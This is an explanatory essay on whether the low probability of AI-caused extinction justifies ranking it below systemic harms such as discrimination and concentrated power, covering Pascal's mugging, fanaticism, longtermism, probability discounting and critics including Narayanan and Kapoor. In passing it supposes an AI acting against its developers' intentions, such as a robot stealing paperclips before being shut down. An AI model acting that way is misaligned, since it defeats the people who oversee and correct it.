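# Does low probability justify ranking AI catastrophe below systemic harms? Pascal's mugging, fanaticism and probability discounting

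## Background: expected value, Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. A stranger makes an implausible promise or threat, and a careful reasoner gives in because the stranger can raise the stakes faster than the reasoner's belief in the story falls. Some critics use the name for concern about human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI). Their objection matters when a government or charitable funder with a limited budget has to rank the dangers of AI and someone argues that catastrophe is too improbable to count.

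An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Systemic harms are large social harms from the widespread use of AI, such as entrenched discrimination, job loss, concentrated power and democratic decline. Hardly anyone disputes that an existential catastrophe would be worse. The disagreement is over how far the size of a loss can make up for its low probability, and the usual starting point is expected value.

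### Expected value

The expected value of an option is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a health ministry can fund either a clinic that will certainly save 10 lives or a vaccine project with a 1% chance of saving 2,000 lives and a 99% chance of saving nobody. The clinic's expected value is 10 lives and the vaccine project's is 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 lives, so a ministry that ranks by expected value picks the vaccine project, even though it will very probably fail. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe this method as treating a 10% chance of an outcome worth U like a certain outcome worth 0.1 × U, though they think it is unworkable for AI policy.

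People often reason this way without calculating expected values. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, imagines a woman with a slight cough who skips her mother's birthday because her grandfather will be there and the cough might be COVID-19. The cough is almost certainly an allergy, so staying home will almost certainly only disappoint her mother. Staying home can still be the right choice, because infecting her grandfather would be so much worse than missing a party.

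The most likely result of the vaccine project is that it saves no lives, so choosing it for its expected value needs a defence. One defence is that over many gambles, the average gain per gamble will very probably be close to the expected value of each. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) shows that this defence fails when even a long series of gambles is unlikely to include a win. In its example, Satan offers humanity a gamble every fifty years, and each loss brings everyone fifty years of agony. He makes 20 million offers, and the chance of even one win across all of them is one in a googolplex, a number with too many digits to write down. The prize is big enough that each gamble has a positive expected value. But accepting every gamble would almost surely lead to a billion years of agony, so refusing them all is overwhelmingly likely to turn out better.

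Economists and philosophers often use expected *utility* instead of expected value. Utility is a function of value, but it need not rise in proportion to value. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* explains that each additional unit of value may add less utility than the last, and that total utility may even have an upper bound. If it does, no outcome, however large, can count for more than that maximum. Pascal's mugging is aimed at people whose utility is unbounded.

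### The mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) about 7.6 trillion layers tall, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger than that.

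Most people would answer that the story is absurdly improbable, and it is, but its probability need not fall as fast as the number of victims rises. Yudkowsky had in mind Solomonoff induction, a formal way of assigning probabilities in which a hypothesis is less probable the longer the shortest computer program that describes it. Each additional binary digit in the program halves the probability. But a very short program can specify 3↑↑↑↑3, so putting that number into the threat lowers its probability only a little while vastly increasing the number of lives at stake. Yudkowsky gives the example of a fraction written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that fraction still gives, for practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

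He worried less about people, who would dismiss the mugger, than about an AI built to always act on expected-value calculations. He had no solution, but wrote that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars.

In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom replaced the threat with a promise and used specific numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet in exchange for a much larger sum tomorrow. Pascal refuses, giving perhaps a 1-in-1,000 chance that the mugger would return with ten times the money. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, Pascal replies that so large a payment is far less likely. This reply works as long as Pascal's confidence that he will be paid keeps falling as the promised sum grows.

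So the mugger claims magic. He says he can deliver any finite amount of happiness he chooses to promise, and asks how likely it is that he has such powers and will keep his word, however extravagant the promise. Pascal settles on 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. Once he has given a single probability for promises of every size, the rest is multiplication:

- The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal.
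- A promise of 10¹⁶ extra happy days has an expected value of 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 1 day, so the deal breaks even.
- The mugger offers 10¹⁸ days. The expected value is 100 days, or 99 after subtracting the wallet.

Pascal values happy days without limit, counts 2,000 of them as exactly twice as good as 1,000, and does not discount them for risk or delay, so he hands over the wallet.

Being more sceptical would not have helped Pascal. If he had put the probability at 10⁻³⁰, the mugger could have promised 10³² days and reached the same expected surplus. Giving up c for a probability p of gaining N has positive expected value whenever p × N is greater than c, so for any fixed p above zero, the mugger only has to name an N larger than c/p. Pascal could refuse every offer if his probability fell at least as fast as the promise rose, so that p × N never exceeded c. Yudkowsky's example is a reason to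 doubt that a principled way of assigning probabilities will guarantee this, because some enormous numbers are easy to describe.

Another reply is that the stranger might do the reverse of what he says and kill the people *because* Pascal paid, so perhaps the possibilities on each side cancel. But they would have to cancel exactly. If paying makes the good outcome even slightly more likely than the bad one, that tiny difference, multiplied by the same enormous stake, outweighs the money Pascal would lose. Pascal's remaining options are to put a ceiling on value or to ignore probabilities below some threshold, an approach philosophers call probability discounting.

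### How the mugging differs from Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that one should bet on God's existence even if it seems improbable, because the reward for a believer is infinite. As The Philosophers' Magazine explains in its article on the wager, an infinite reward makes the expected value infinite no matter how small the chance.

The infinite payoff in Pascal's wager also makes the wager easy to criticise. Yudkowsky points out that for every god who rewards belief, one can imagine another who rewards disbelief, and since the infinite payoffs are all the same size, it is easy to argue that they cancel. Critics can also doubt that infinite value makes sense at all. In Bostrom's story of the mugging, Pascal raises this doubt just before he pays, and the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite". The mugging keeps the tiny probability but removes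 the infinity, and its conclusion is still hard to accept. Objections to infinite value therefore don't answer the mugger, and they do little to weaken the usual arguments about extinction, which rely on a very large but finite number of lives.

### Fanaticism

The mugger's success does not depend on magic or on any particular number. It depends on a general view about gambles, which philosophers call fanaticism:

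> For any probability p > 0 and any finite value u, there is a finite value U such that a gamble that yields U with probability p, and nothing otherwise, is better than getting u for certain.

Fanaticism holds that for any sure good and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the sure good. A fanatic can still turn down most long shots, because their prizes may not be large enough. For example, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving ten lives is worse than saving one life for certain.

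Anyone who maximizes expected value and sets no upper limit on value has to accept fanaticism, because a gamble with probability p of a payoff U has a higher expected value than a certain payoff u whenever U is greater than u/p. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives a numerical example, a choice between saving 1,000 lives for sure and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has an expected value of a million lives, a thousand times that of the safe option, but whoever takes it will almost certainly save no one and let a thousand people die.

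Wilkinson describes a similar choice for a donor with $2,000. The money can go to mosquito nets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or to research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, which might conceivably sustain blissful minds in the distant future. Even if the research donation has only a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making the difference, its expected value is higher when enough future minds are at stake. Wilkinson's original version has infinitely many minds, but a large enough finite number gives the same result. He admits that he finds this conclusion counterintuitive, but he defends fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

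Russell defines a parallel view about losses, negative fanaticism, which holds that for any finite loss and any probability above zero, some larger loss is so bad that it is better to suffer the smaller one for certain than to face that probability of the larger one. Spending to reduce extinction risk can fit either version of fanaticism, as insurance against an enormous loss or as a way of buying a slightly better chance at an enormous future. Russell notes that accepting both versions or neither is natural but not logically required.

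Anti-fanaticism is the opposing view that some probabilities are too small for any prize to make the gamble better. Intuition mostly favors this view. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, asks the reader to choose between a hundred years of excellent life and a gamble with a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of an even better life and instant death otherwise. Few people would gamble, however good the better life was. Tarsney also points out an intermediate position, that rationality may require neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical preferences, so a successful argument against one view does not establish the other.

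### Longtermism and the stakes of extinction

None of this would trouble a budget committee if prizes of the necessary size existed only in stories. Longtermism is the reason some philosophers think they are real. It is the view that the effects of our acts on the far future usually matter most. (Some authors use the word for something milder. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe it roughly as the view that improving the long-term future is *a* key moral priority.)

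The argument begins with an estimate of the number of future lives. Greaves and MacAskill suppose that humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammalian species, a million years, or 10⁴ centuries. At 10¹⁰ people per century, that makes 10¹⁴ future lives, more than 10,000 for every person alive today. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper reaches the same figure by assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for the billion years in which the Earth stays habitable, again with ten billion lives per century.

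With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, cutting the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) has the same expected value as saving a million lives (10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁴ = 10⁶). Greaves and MacAskill consider the 10¹⁴ figure very conservative because it gives no weight to space settlement or conscious digital minds. On their larger estimates, the same cut in risk is worth far more.

| Expected future lives | What lies behind the estimate | Expected value of cutting extinction risk by 10⁻⁸ |
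|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Life on Earth only, for a million years | 1 million lives |
| 10¹⁸ | For instance, a one-in-a-billion chance of 10²⁷ lives across the solar system | 10 billion lives |
| 10²⁴ | Some weight on wider space settlement and digital minds | 10 quadrillion lives |

The argument resembles the mugging more closely with the larger estimates in the table. With the 10¹⁴ estimate, the only tiny number in the calculation is the change in risk, but much of the value in the larger estimates also comes from improbable futures. Greaves and MacAskill sympathize with readers who would not want the whole case to rest on those futures, so they also consider the lower figures. They name fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

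Other calculations are much more extreme. Tarsney cites an estimate by Bostrom that an interstellar civilization could support at least 10⁵² lives. If that estimate has a 1% chance of being right, changing the probability of reaching such a future by even 10⁻³⁰ is worth 10²⁰ lives in expectation, which outweighs almost any sure benefit to people alive now. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) rewrites Bostrom's dialogue along these lines. The mugger is in a pub and wants someone to buy him a pint. He relies on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the minuscule chance that an everyday action will affect it, rather than on magic.

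The calculation rests on a moral premise as well as on probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that whether extinction is unfathomably bad depends on whether one counts all the people, physical or simulated, who might have existed. Someone who counts only the roughly 8 billion people alive today gets a much smaller result from the same cut in risk: 8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁸, or about 80 lives. That is still worth paying for at the right price. But with the stakes fixed at 8 billion, a funder can no longer offset an ever smaller probability by assuming a larger future population, and the case for acting depends on how much the money can reduce the risk.

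## Identifying which objection is being made

People who call concern about AI extinction a Pascal's mugging may be making any of at least four objections. Some mean that the probability of extinction is too small to bother with. Others have a different complaint, which a rule for ignoring small probabilities may not support. A question or two is usually enough to find out which objection someone is making.

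| Objection | Question for the objector | Telltale answer |
|---|---|---|
| The probability is too tiny to count | Would you change your mind if a well-founded estimate of 5% appeared? | Yes, and a rough estimate from people I trust would do |
| Astronomical numbers of future people inflate the stakes | Would you still object if the calculation counted only people alive today? | No |
| The number has no basis | Would you act on a 5% estimate with no data or model behind it? | No, but I would act on one that had them |
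| The state may not restrict freedom on contested guesses | Would you accept the same estimate as a reason to fund research? | Yes, but not as a reason to ban anything |

A well-founded estimate of 5% would satisfy both a critic who thinks the probability is tiny and one who thinks the number is baseless, so also asking about a 5% estimate that nobody can justify helps tell them apart. The well-founded estimate would also largely satisfy a critic who thinks the stakes are inflated, since a 5% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, even without counting people not yet born. People can hold several of these objections at once, but only the objection about tiny probabilities is an argument for probability discounting. Anyone who makes it needs to specify a discounting threshold, the probability below which an outcome stops counting.

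*How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) is a good test case for the question about people alive today. In it, the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains why he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He writes that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. That is 0.001 multiplied by the present population of the world, so the objection to astronomical numbers doesn't apply. One can still doubt the 0.1%, which is a lot for a group of mathematicians to achieve. Gowers presents it only as a hypothetical, and admits that he doesn't really know how worried he ought to be.

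### High stakes and low probabilities

Yudkowsky has come to regret the name "Pascal's mugging" because people now use it for the feeling of being mugged by any charitable appeal with very high stakes, whether or not the probability is low. He thinks Pascal's wager is a bad argument because the probability is low, and high stakes are not evidence of a low probability. For example, a patient deciding whether to have heart surgery has their life at stake, but the probabilities involved are not tiny.

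Yudkowsky also thinks that ordinary claims about the physical universe cannot produce the puzzle he had in mind. He says the stakes would have to be something like 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, or larger, to outweigh the probability that a hypothesis loses by being complicated. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, which he counts as a small number for this purpose. He may be right about the puzzle, but fanaticism can arise with much smaller stakes, such as the 10⁵² future lives in Bostrom's estimate.

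Like the critics, Yudkowsky rejects any argument for reducing existential risk that multiplies a tiny probability by a huge impact. He reasons that if one project has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, another should have a better chance of an equally large effect. That is a guess about which opportunities exist. Still, because he rejects such arguments, he and a critic who calls the probability tiny disagree mainly about how large it is.

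People in the field do not give tiny probabilities of extinction. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the blog Thing of Things, describes asking people who work on AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade. They gave answers like 10%, 20% and 50%, and sometimes 99%. Nobody gave a probability of one in a sextillion and argued that it mattered because septillions of people are still to come. The blogger reluctantly gives a figure of about 1%, roughly the chance that a person has coeliac disease.

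If those numbers are even roughly right, the objection that the probability is too small fails, but a critic can still object that the numbers have no basis. The blogger partly concedes this by pointing out that people who find the evidence for imminent extinction convincing take jobs trying to prevent it, and that those are the people who answered the question.

Arguments about AI risk often go wrong because it is unclear which objection is being made. A sceptic calls the worry Pascalian, and an advocate answers that 10% is not a small probability. The sceptic, who may never have meant that the probability was small, replies that the 10% is made up. Anyone who accepts the set-up of Pascal's original wager reaches its conclusion without examining the evidence for God, and sceptics who say "Pascalian" often mean this feature. They object to changing the law because of reasoning with no track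 record, so an argument about which percentages are big enough to act on is unlikely to persuade them.

### Two critics who made the charge

The journalist Dylan Matthews made this objection in Vox in 2015, after a weekend at Google talking with people about charity. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021) reproduces part of the article. When Matthews questioned the priority given to AI risk, people commonly responded that even a "very, very, very small likelihood" of reducing it outweighed global poverty, because 10⁵² future people might exist. He replied that one could use this logic to defend just about anything.

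Matthews had no faith that anyone understood the risks well enough to tell how much a donation would reduce the odds of doom. A passage in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), a response to Matthews, illustrates this worry with two possible reductions, 10⁻¹⁷ and 10⁻⁶⁵. With 10⁵² lives at stake, the first would save 10³⁵ lives in expectation and the second would save 10⁻¹³ of a life.

So Matthews was making three of the objections at once: the probability was tiny, the stakes were inflated and the numbers had no basis. The inflated stakes were the main problem. If the calculation counts only 8 billion people, even the larger estimated reduction in risk saves an expected 8 × 10⁻⁸ lives, and it no longer matters which estimate is right. The comparison with Pascal was fair to the argument Matthews had heard, which combined a minuscule probability with an astronomical population, but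 it would not be fair to Gowers's calculation.

Matthews has since shifted his position. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026), he says that "whiffing it in 2015" taught him to take this group's wild-seeming predictions much more seriously. One of his examples is Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 report on the pace of AI, which projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, when the actual figure was heading for $650–700 billion. Being right about investment does not show that the group is right about extinction. Still, a better track record would be expected to sway someone who doubted the basis of the numbers, though it should not sway someone who rejects multiplying small probabilities by large stakes.

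The writer Cory Doctorow preferred the older comparison, to Pascal's wager. His *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), published on Pluralistic, recounts a panel in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning. Bengio insisted several times that the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing terrible harm made it wildly irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow objects by asking, "how do you know when you've lost?" By his count, people have spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to create a godlike machine without succeeding, and he sees no amount of failure that would persuade them to stop.

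Doctorow gives no probability. He seems most bothered that no result would ever count against the prediction, which is a version of the complaint that the probability has no basis. His objection doesn't answer Bengio, because AI's builders bet the trillions on success, while Bengio was asking for precautions against what they might build. The danger that worries Bengio would shrink if the builders gave up.

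Doctorow does put present harms first, but for a different reason. He doubts that current techniques will lead to intelligence at all, whereas he thinks corporations that have escaped public control already endanger human survival. He proposes to Bengio that they deal with the corporations now, and promises to help fight the "evil god" if it is still a threat afterwards. He disagrees with Bengio about what AI will be able to do, and a well-founded estimate of 5% would presumably change his mind.

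### Narayanan and Kapoor on Pascal's wager

Narayanan and Kapoor invoke Pascal in one essay and rank systemic harms above catastrophe in another, for different reasons. A reader who puts the two together could easily take them to be saying that catastrophe is too improbable to count.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* mentions Pascal. This 2024 essay appeared in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, which shares its name with a 2025 essay by the same writers. Near the beginning, the 2024 essay grants that a 10% risk of extinction over a few decades would obviously make the issue a top priority for society. It then asks whether anyone would take seriously an 80% probability of aliens landing within ten years if it came without evidence. Nobody would, even though 80% is a high probability.

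The warning about Pascal's wager comes much later, after a long argument that forecasters of AI extinction have neither comparable past events nor a reliable theory to work from. Narayanan and Kapoor write that counting every life that extinction would prevent leads logically to making existential risk everyone's top priority all the time. This reminds them of Pascal's wager, and they are glad that policymakers give little credence to reasoning with infinities. This is the objection about inflated stakes, though the usual arguments about future people involve no infinities.

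Narayanan and Kapoor then leave future people out. They say that even catastrophes short of extinction put billions of lives at stake, so the expected harm from a 1% risk is high enough to have drastic implications. Governments would need to increase spending on the problem by orders of magnitude and consider "draconian measures such as stopping AI development". A critic who thought 1% too small to count would have said so at this point. Narayanan and Kapoor instead argue that because a 1% estimate would justify so much, it is vital to understand that no methodology backs it.

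They describe their objection as empirical and allow that AI risk forecasts could in theory become reliable, though they don't expect it, so a well-founded estimate of 5% ought to change their minds. They also suspect that existing forecasts may be vast overestimates. When Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic. That would put an optimistic estimate at roughly 0.015%, or 1 in 7,000. Their remark was about who counts as an optimist, and they don't propose any probability below which a government should stop caring.

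### The objection about freedom

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue in the 2024 essay that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who act on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public, and they can't if the forecaster has no explanation to give. Their example is a restriction on open releases of AI models, under which people and companies who benefit from those models would have to give them up because of a speculative future risk.

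The force of this argument depends on who is deciding and what they plan to do. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to extinction forecasts as an academic activity, and they say forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. A foundation that funds research restricts nobody, so the argument doesn't stop it from acting on an estimate it finds persuasive. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they make a similar distinction within government policy, between requiring licences to develop certain AI models and spending more on defences. They add that nobody knows how to account for violating a principle of liberal democracy in a cost-benefit calculation.

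The argument puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor say so openly, which is why they examine how forecasts might be too high but not how they might be too low. Thing of Things puts the burden on the other side, arguing that if nobody can be sure a technology won't kill everyone, that uncertainty is itself a reason for strict oversight. It adds that polluters also demanded certainty first about acid rain and the ozone layer.

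The principle about freedom does not obviously settle this dispute, because "this technology is safe enough to release" is also a controversial belief, and the people who would bear the danger could reasonably reject it. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the burden of proof, it follows only that a government may not use certain means against a risk, not that the risk is less important than discrimination or job loss.

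### Why they rank systemic harms higher

The ranking comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, where Narayanan and Kapoor write that systemic risks become far more important than catastrophic ones "if AI is normal technology". By "normal" they mean a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that will change society over decades, as electricity did. In such a world, organizations would not trust a system with consequential decisions until it had proved reliable in less critical ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

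They rank systemic harms higher in that world because of who causes them. Discrimination, inequality, concentrated power and democratic decline arise when people and organizations use AI to advance their own interests, and AI amplifies instabilities that society already has. None of this requires a machine to escape human control, so better control over machines would not prevent it. They cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent because it brought harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality. They think such harms are unlikely to be existential but are still extremely serious.

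The ranking matters to them because defences against one kind of danger can make the other worse. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help to contain a superintelligence, but it also concentrates the market and the power that they expect people to abuse. Releasing models openly spreads that power but risks letting a superintelligence loose. If a government could reduce both dangers without any trade-off, it would have much less need to rank them.

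This reasoning doesn't use a probability threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor do call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, by far the most speculative risk they discuss. But they say they have not tried to quantify probabilities and are describing what they see as the median outcome.

This creates a problem for anyone who quotes the ranking without its condition. Suppose an official is 90% confident that AI is normal technology. The ranking applies only if that is true. If it isn't, catastrophe could easily be the bigger concern, so the official needs a further argument for setting aside the other 10%, either that it is small enough to ignore or that the figure is meaningless. Narayanan and Kapoor account for this possibility by recommending policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if their own assumptions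 were wrong. They would have less reason to do so if they thought they could treat the chance of being wrong as zero.

### Their position in 2026

In May 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute published Kapoor and Narayanan's reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson had accepted their account of AI's slow effect on jobs but argued that AI's dangers justified extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that misuse is a real danger, since an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. They expect poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk.

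The argument about freedom is now a matter of degree. An intervention is more extraordinary if it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal government through emergency declarations and executive orders. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan do not rule out precaution, and they regard US export controls on chips as a modest measure.

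Much of their case against limiting access to AI is practical. They estimate that openly available models trail the most capable ones by months, so restrictions would delay access only briefly and would have to become more and more intrusive to keep working. They would rather build resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, for example by helping hospitals find their own security flaws and by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

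In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organization in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They summarize their worldview in four theses, none of which depends on catastrophe being improbable. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organizational change will hold back its effects on society. They also take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research, and want to measure progress towards it for early warning. They favour a broad portfolio of defences against the risks, in which resilience should become central and alignment, making AI systems act as people intend, remains one part.

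## Fixing the probability: the catastrophe, the policy or one person's contribution

A critic who says that the probability is too small to count could mean the probability that an AI catastrophe happens, that a particular policy prevents one, or that one person's money or work does. These probabilities can easily differ by a factor of a million. The probability of a catastrophe may be far above a discounting threshold, while the probability that any one person's contribution prevents it is far below.

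### One risk, three numbers

Suppose there is a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, and a government is considering a national safety programme that would cut this risk by one hundredth, from 5% to 4.95%. The difference-making probability of an act or policy is the probability that it changes whether the catastrophe happens. For this programme it is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 5 in 10,000. If 10,000 people contribute and each accounts for an equal share of the effect, the difference-making probability of one person's contribution is 0.0005 ÷ 10,000, or 5 in 100 million.

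Suppose also that the programme costs $1 billion and that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive.

| Event | Probability | Expected lives | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe happens | 5% (1 in 20) | 400 million lost | – |
| The programme prevents it | 5 in 10,000 (1 in 2,000) | 4 million saved | $1 billion |
| One person's contribution prevents it | 5 in 100 million (1 in 20 million) | 400 saved | $100,000 |

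The programme and the single contribution both save one life in expectation for every $250, so someone who maximizes expected value has no reason to treat them differently. Someone who discounts small probabilities may have to treat them differently. If probabilities below one in a million are ignored, for example, the government should take the programme seriously, while each of the 10,000 contributors should regard their own part in it as worthless.

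Here, "cuts the risk by 1%" means by 1% of the existing 5%, which lowers it to 4.95%. A cut of one percentage point, from 5% to 4%, would be 20 times as large.

The contributor's figure of 5 in 100 million is also only an average. If the programme does nothing until it is fully funded, a contributor who completes the total changes the probability by the full 5 in 10,000, while one who gives to an appeal that stalls halfway doesn't change it at all. People who don't know which position they are in have to weigh the possibilities, and their estimate could be higher or lower than the average.

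### Why a high risk of catastrophe is not enough

Critics often call AI safety a Pascal's mugging, and advocates reply that the risk of catastrophe is far too high for that. A thought experiment that circulated online in April 2026 is a criticism of both arguments. In it, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think he is almost certainly lying and say that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging. He replies that it can't be, because the probability of hell is 50%.

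A 50% probability of disaster is no reason to hand over the wallet, because the stranger has given no evidence that he can do anything about the disaster. The AI safety workers who put the risk of extinction at 10% or 50% likewise have an answer for someone who finds extinction far-fetched, but not yet for someone who doubts that a donation would change anything, which was one of Matthews's doubts in 2015.

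The probability of the catastrophe still matters because no policy can remove more risk than there is. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were one in a trillion, no policy could have a better than one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing it, and the critic would need no further argument. If the chance is 5%, the critic has to look at what the policy or the donation would do.

The person who devised the thought experiment says the critics are wrong because one person's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is not very small. The outcome is still open, and most people are about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. This is the weaker half of the argument, because an indirect connection to a president is very different from changing the president's mind, and it doesn't provide an estimate of the probability.

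A contributor should also subtract the chance of making things worse. Many people who work on AI safety think some respected projects in the field increase the danger, though they disagree about which ones. If a contribution has a 15 in 100 million chance of preventing the catastrophe and a 10 in 100 million chance of causing it, the net reduction in risk is 5 in 100 million.

Pascal pays for a tiny chance of a reward he would otherwise have no prospect of getting, whereas the contributor in the example slightly raises humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is already 95%. An Effective Altruism Forum summary of Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes such cases as small differences between intermediate probabilities.

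So a rule that ignores improbable *outcomes* doesn't excuse the contributor, since neither survival nor catastrophe is improbable. The critic needs a broader principle. Tarsney formulates one, on which a large enough certain improvement is better than a small enough shift in probability from any outcome, however bad, to any other, however good.

### Kosonen's No Difference Argument

A donor could argue that their chance of making a difference to an existential catastrophe is so small that they should ignore it. Kosonen calls this the No Difference Argument. She rejects it in her thesis and again in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen, 2023).

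Kosonen's example is a donor called Shivani who has $10,000. She could spend it on mosquito nets and save about 2.5 lives, at a little over $4,000 each, or she could give it to AI safety. The AI safety figures come from Greaves and MacAskill, who assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next hundred years and suppose that $1 billion of spending would cut that chance by a hundredth, to 0.099%. Shivani's share of that billion gives her a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing the catastrophe.

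The argument divides the possibilities into three:

- AI causes a catastrophe whatever Shivani does (about 0.1%).
- AI causes a catastrophe unless she donates (1 in 10 billion).
- AI causes no catastrophe whatever she does (about 99.9%).

If her threshold is above 1 in 10 billion, she ignores the middle possibility. In the other two, her donation changes nothing, so she should buy the nets.

Critics can find much smaller numbers in the same chapter. *In Defense of Timidity*, a paper in favour of discounting tiny probabilities, draws on it for the claim that a $4,000 donation has about a 1 in 125 trillion chance of averting extinction by pandemic. *In Defense of Timidity* offers this only as an order of magnitude, and it depends on these assumptions:

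- The chance of an extinction-level pandemic in the next hundred years is 1 in 22,000. The estimates that Kosonen cites run from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50, and she uses an average of the two methods that give the lower results.
- Spending $250 billion on healthcare systems would cut that chance by a hundredth of itself.
- A donation of $4,000 buys a proportional share of the effect.

Multiplying these together gives about 1 in 138 trillion. Kosonen rounds her figure for a $10,000 donation to 1 in 50 trillion, and scaling that down to the smaller donation gives 1 in 125 trillion. The rounding matters much less than the uncertainty in the first assumption. If the chance of an extinction-level pandemic were 1 in 50, the same donation would have about a 1 in 310 billion chance of averting it.

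The figure also has nothing to do with AI. On the assumptions in Shivani's case, spending $4,000 on AI safety has a 1 in 25 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, 5,000 times higher than that figure. If the risk of catastrophe were 5% instead of 0.1%, the chance would be 1 in 500 million. All of these probabilities are tiny, so the No Difference Argument doesn't depend on choosing the most extreme one.

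### Kosonen's reply

Kosonen replies, in part, that the division into three possibilities is arbitrary. An AI catastrophe could happen in many ways, and if Shivani counted each as a separate possibility, she might ignore all of them even when her total chance of making a difference was high. A donation for mosquito nets raises the same problem, since it will probably save somebody but has only a tiny chance of saving any particular child. Someone who discounts small probabilities needs a reason for grouping the children together and an equally good reason for how they divide up the catastrophes.

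Her more general reply begins with an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. There are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting the asteroid and a small downside to using it. Suppose there are 10 million systems, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance. If every operator fires, the chance that at least one system succeeds is about 99.995%. But an operator who ignores one-in-a-million chances considers only the downside and does nothing, so if all the operators reason this way, the asteroid will almost certainly hit.

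Kosonen thinks discounters can escape this result only by taking other people's choices into account and asking whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. She calls this Collective Difference-Making. It might mean lowering the threshold until such disasters no longer arise, or judging everyone's choices together as if one person faced them all in turn. Under either version, Shivani cannot dismiss her donation, because she and the other donors together have a much better chance of making a difference than she has alone. A discounter who rejects Collective Difference-Making has to accept the asteroid disaster. Kosonen concludes that the No Difference Argument fails in both cases.

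Considering everyone's payments together doesn't strengthen the case for paying Pascal's mugger. If a googolplex of people each paid him, all their rewards would depend on whether he has magical powers, so the group's chance of a reward would be as small as each person's. Contributions to AI safety research also share some of their uncertainty. If the research rests on a mistaken idea of how AI will work, 10,000 contributions could all fail.

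Even so, the group in Shivani's case is in a much weaker position than the asteroid's defenders, who will almost certainly succeed if they all act. On the figures Kosonen uses, spending $1 billion on AI safety has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, an estimate she calls conservative. In the worked example, all 10,000 contributions together add up to a probability of 5 in 10,000 at most. So thinking collectively helps Shivani only if the probability for the programme as a whole is above the threshold.

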